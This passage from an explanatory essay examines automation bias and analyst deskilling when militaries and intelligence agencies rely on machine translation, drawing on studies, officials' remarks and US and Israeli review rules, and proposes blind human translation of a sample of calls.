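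Some argue that people who rely on AI lose the skill they need to catch its mistakes. In CTC Sentinel (2025), Nicholas Clark, a former intelligence officer in American special operations, argues that this reliance may stunt the growth of analysts and operators. He cites a study of essay writers in which those who used ChatGPT showed the least brain activity and put in less effort with each essay. Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* cites a Wharton study which found that people spend less and less time checking a model's results, and sometimes follow it even when they know it is wrong. In the same article, a former senior officer who had worked on deploying AI in combat suggests that measures to keep users sharp may not have been put in place in the hurry to introduce these tools.

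The Foreign Policy Research Institute concedes that AI is faster and cheaper than people, can handle more work, and is good enough for low-stakes tasks, but argues that its quality is too low for war and that correcting machine translations by hand takes too long. It also quotes the head of the Israeli Intelligence Corps' language school, who told an interviewer in 2025 that Gaza had shown "how wrong it was to believe that technology can replace human beings" in language work. He said the army planned to recruit more people with language skills. His view carries some weight because the Israeli army has relied heavily on machine translation of intercepts, though he also runs the school that would train the recruits.

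None of this evidence measures what happens to linguists who spend years correcting machine output. Linguists' skills probably fade without use. In the institute's article, a former US Army Arabic linguist says that many linguists fail their annual language tests, which the article attributes to a lack of support. Automation could make this worse if it took over the ordinary calls that linguists practise on.

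An agency could use the 30 random calls to get some of the benefits of both positions. If the linguist transcribes and translates them before she sees the machine's version, she practices her skills and the machine's text can't influence hers. The agency can then compare the two versions to see how often the machine is wrong. This is slower than correcting a draft, so it makes sense only for a sample.

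### American rules

American rules cover parts of the problem with AI-assisted reports. Directive 206 and its 2024 supplement govern how analysts cite sources, including AI tools. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons aims to keep human judgment over the use of force, so it applies to the decision to fire but not to the report that leads to it.

The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which the State Department published in 2023, urges states to train the people who use or approve military AI so that they understand its limits and are less prone to automation bias. Kahn and colleagues write that nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024. But it is a political commitment and doesn't prescribe any particular check.

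None of these texts includes a rule on how many calls to replay, or a requirement that someone who knows the language check a translation before it supports a finished report. Agencies may have stricter unpublished rules. The Israeli army's stated rule is more specific and requires an Arabic-speaking officer to review any translated call used to identify a target. It did not prevent the mistake over "payment", because the officer who reviewed that call missed the error. Another officer noticed it only because he happened to be there.
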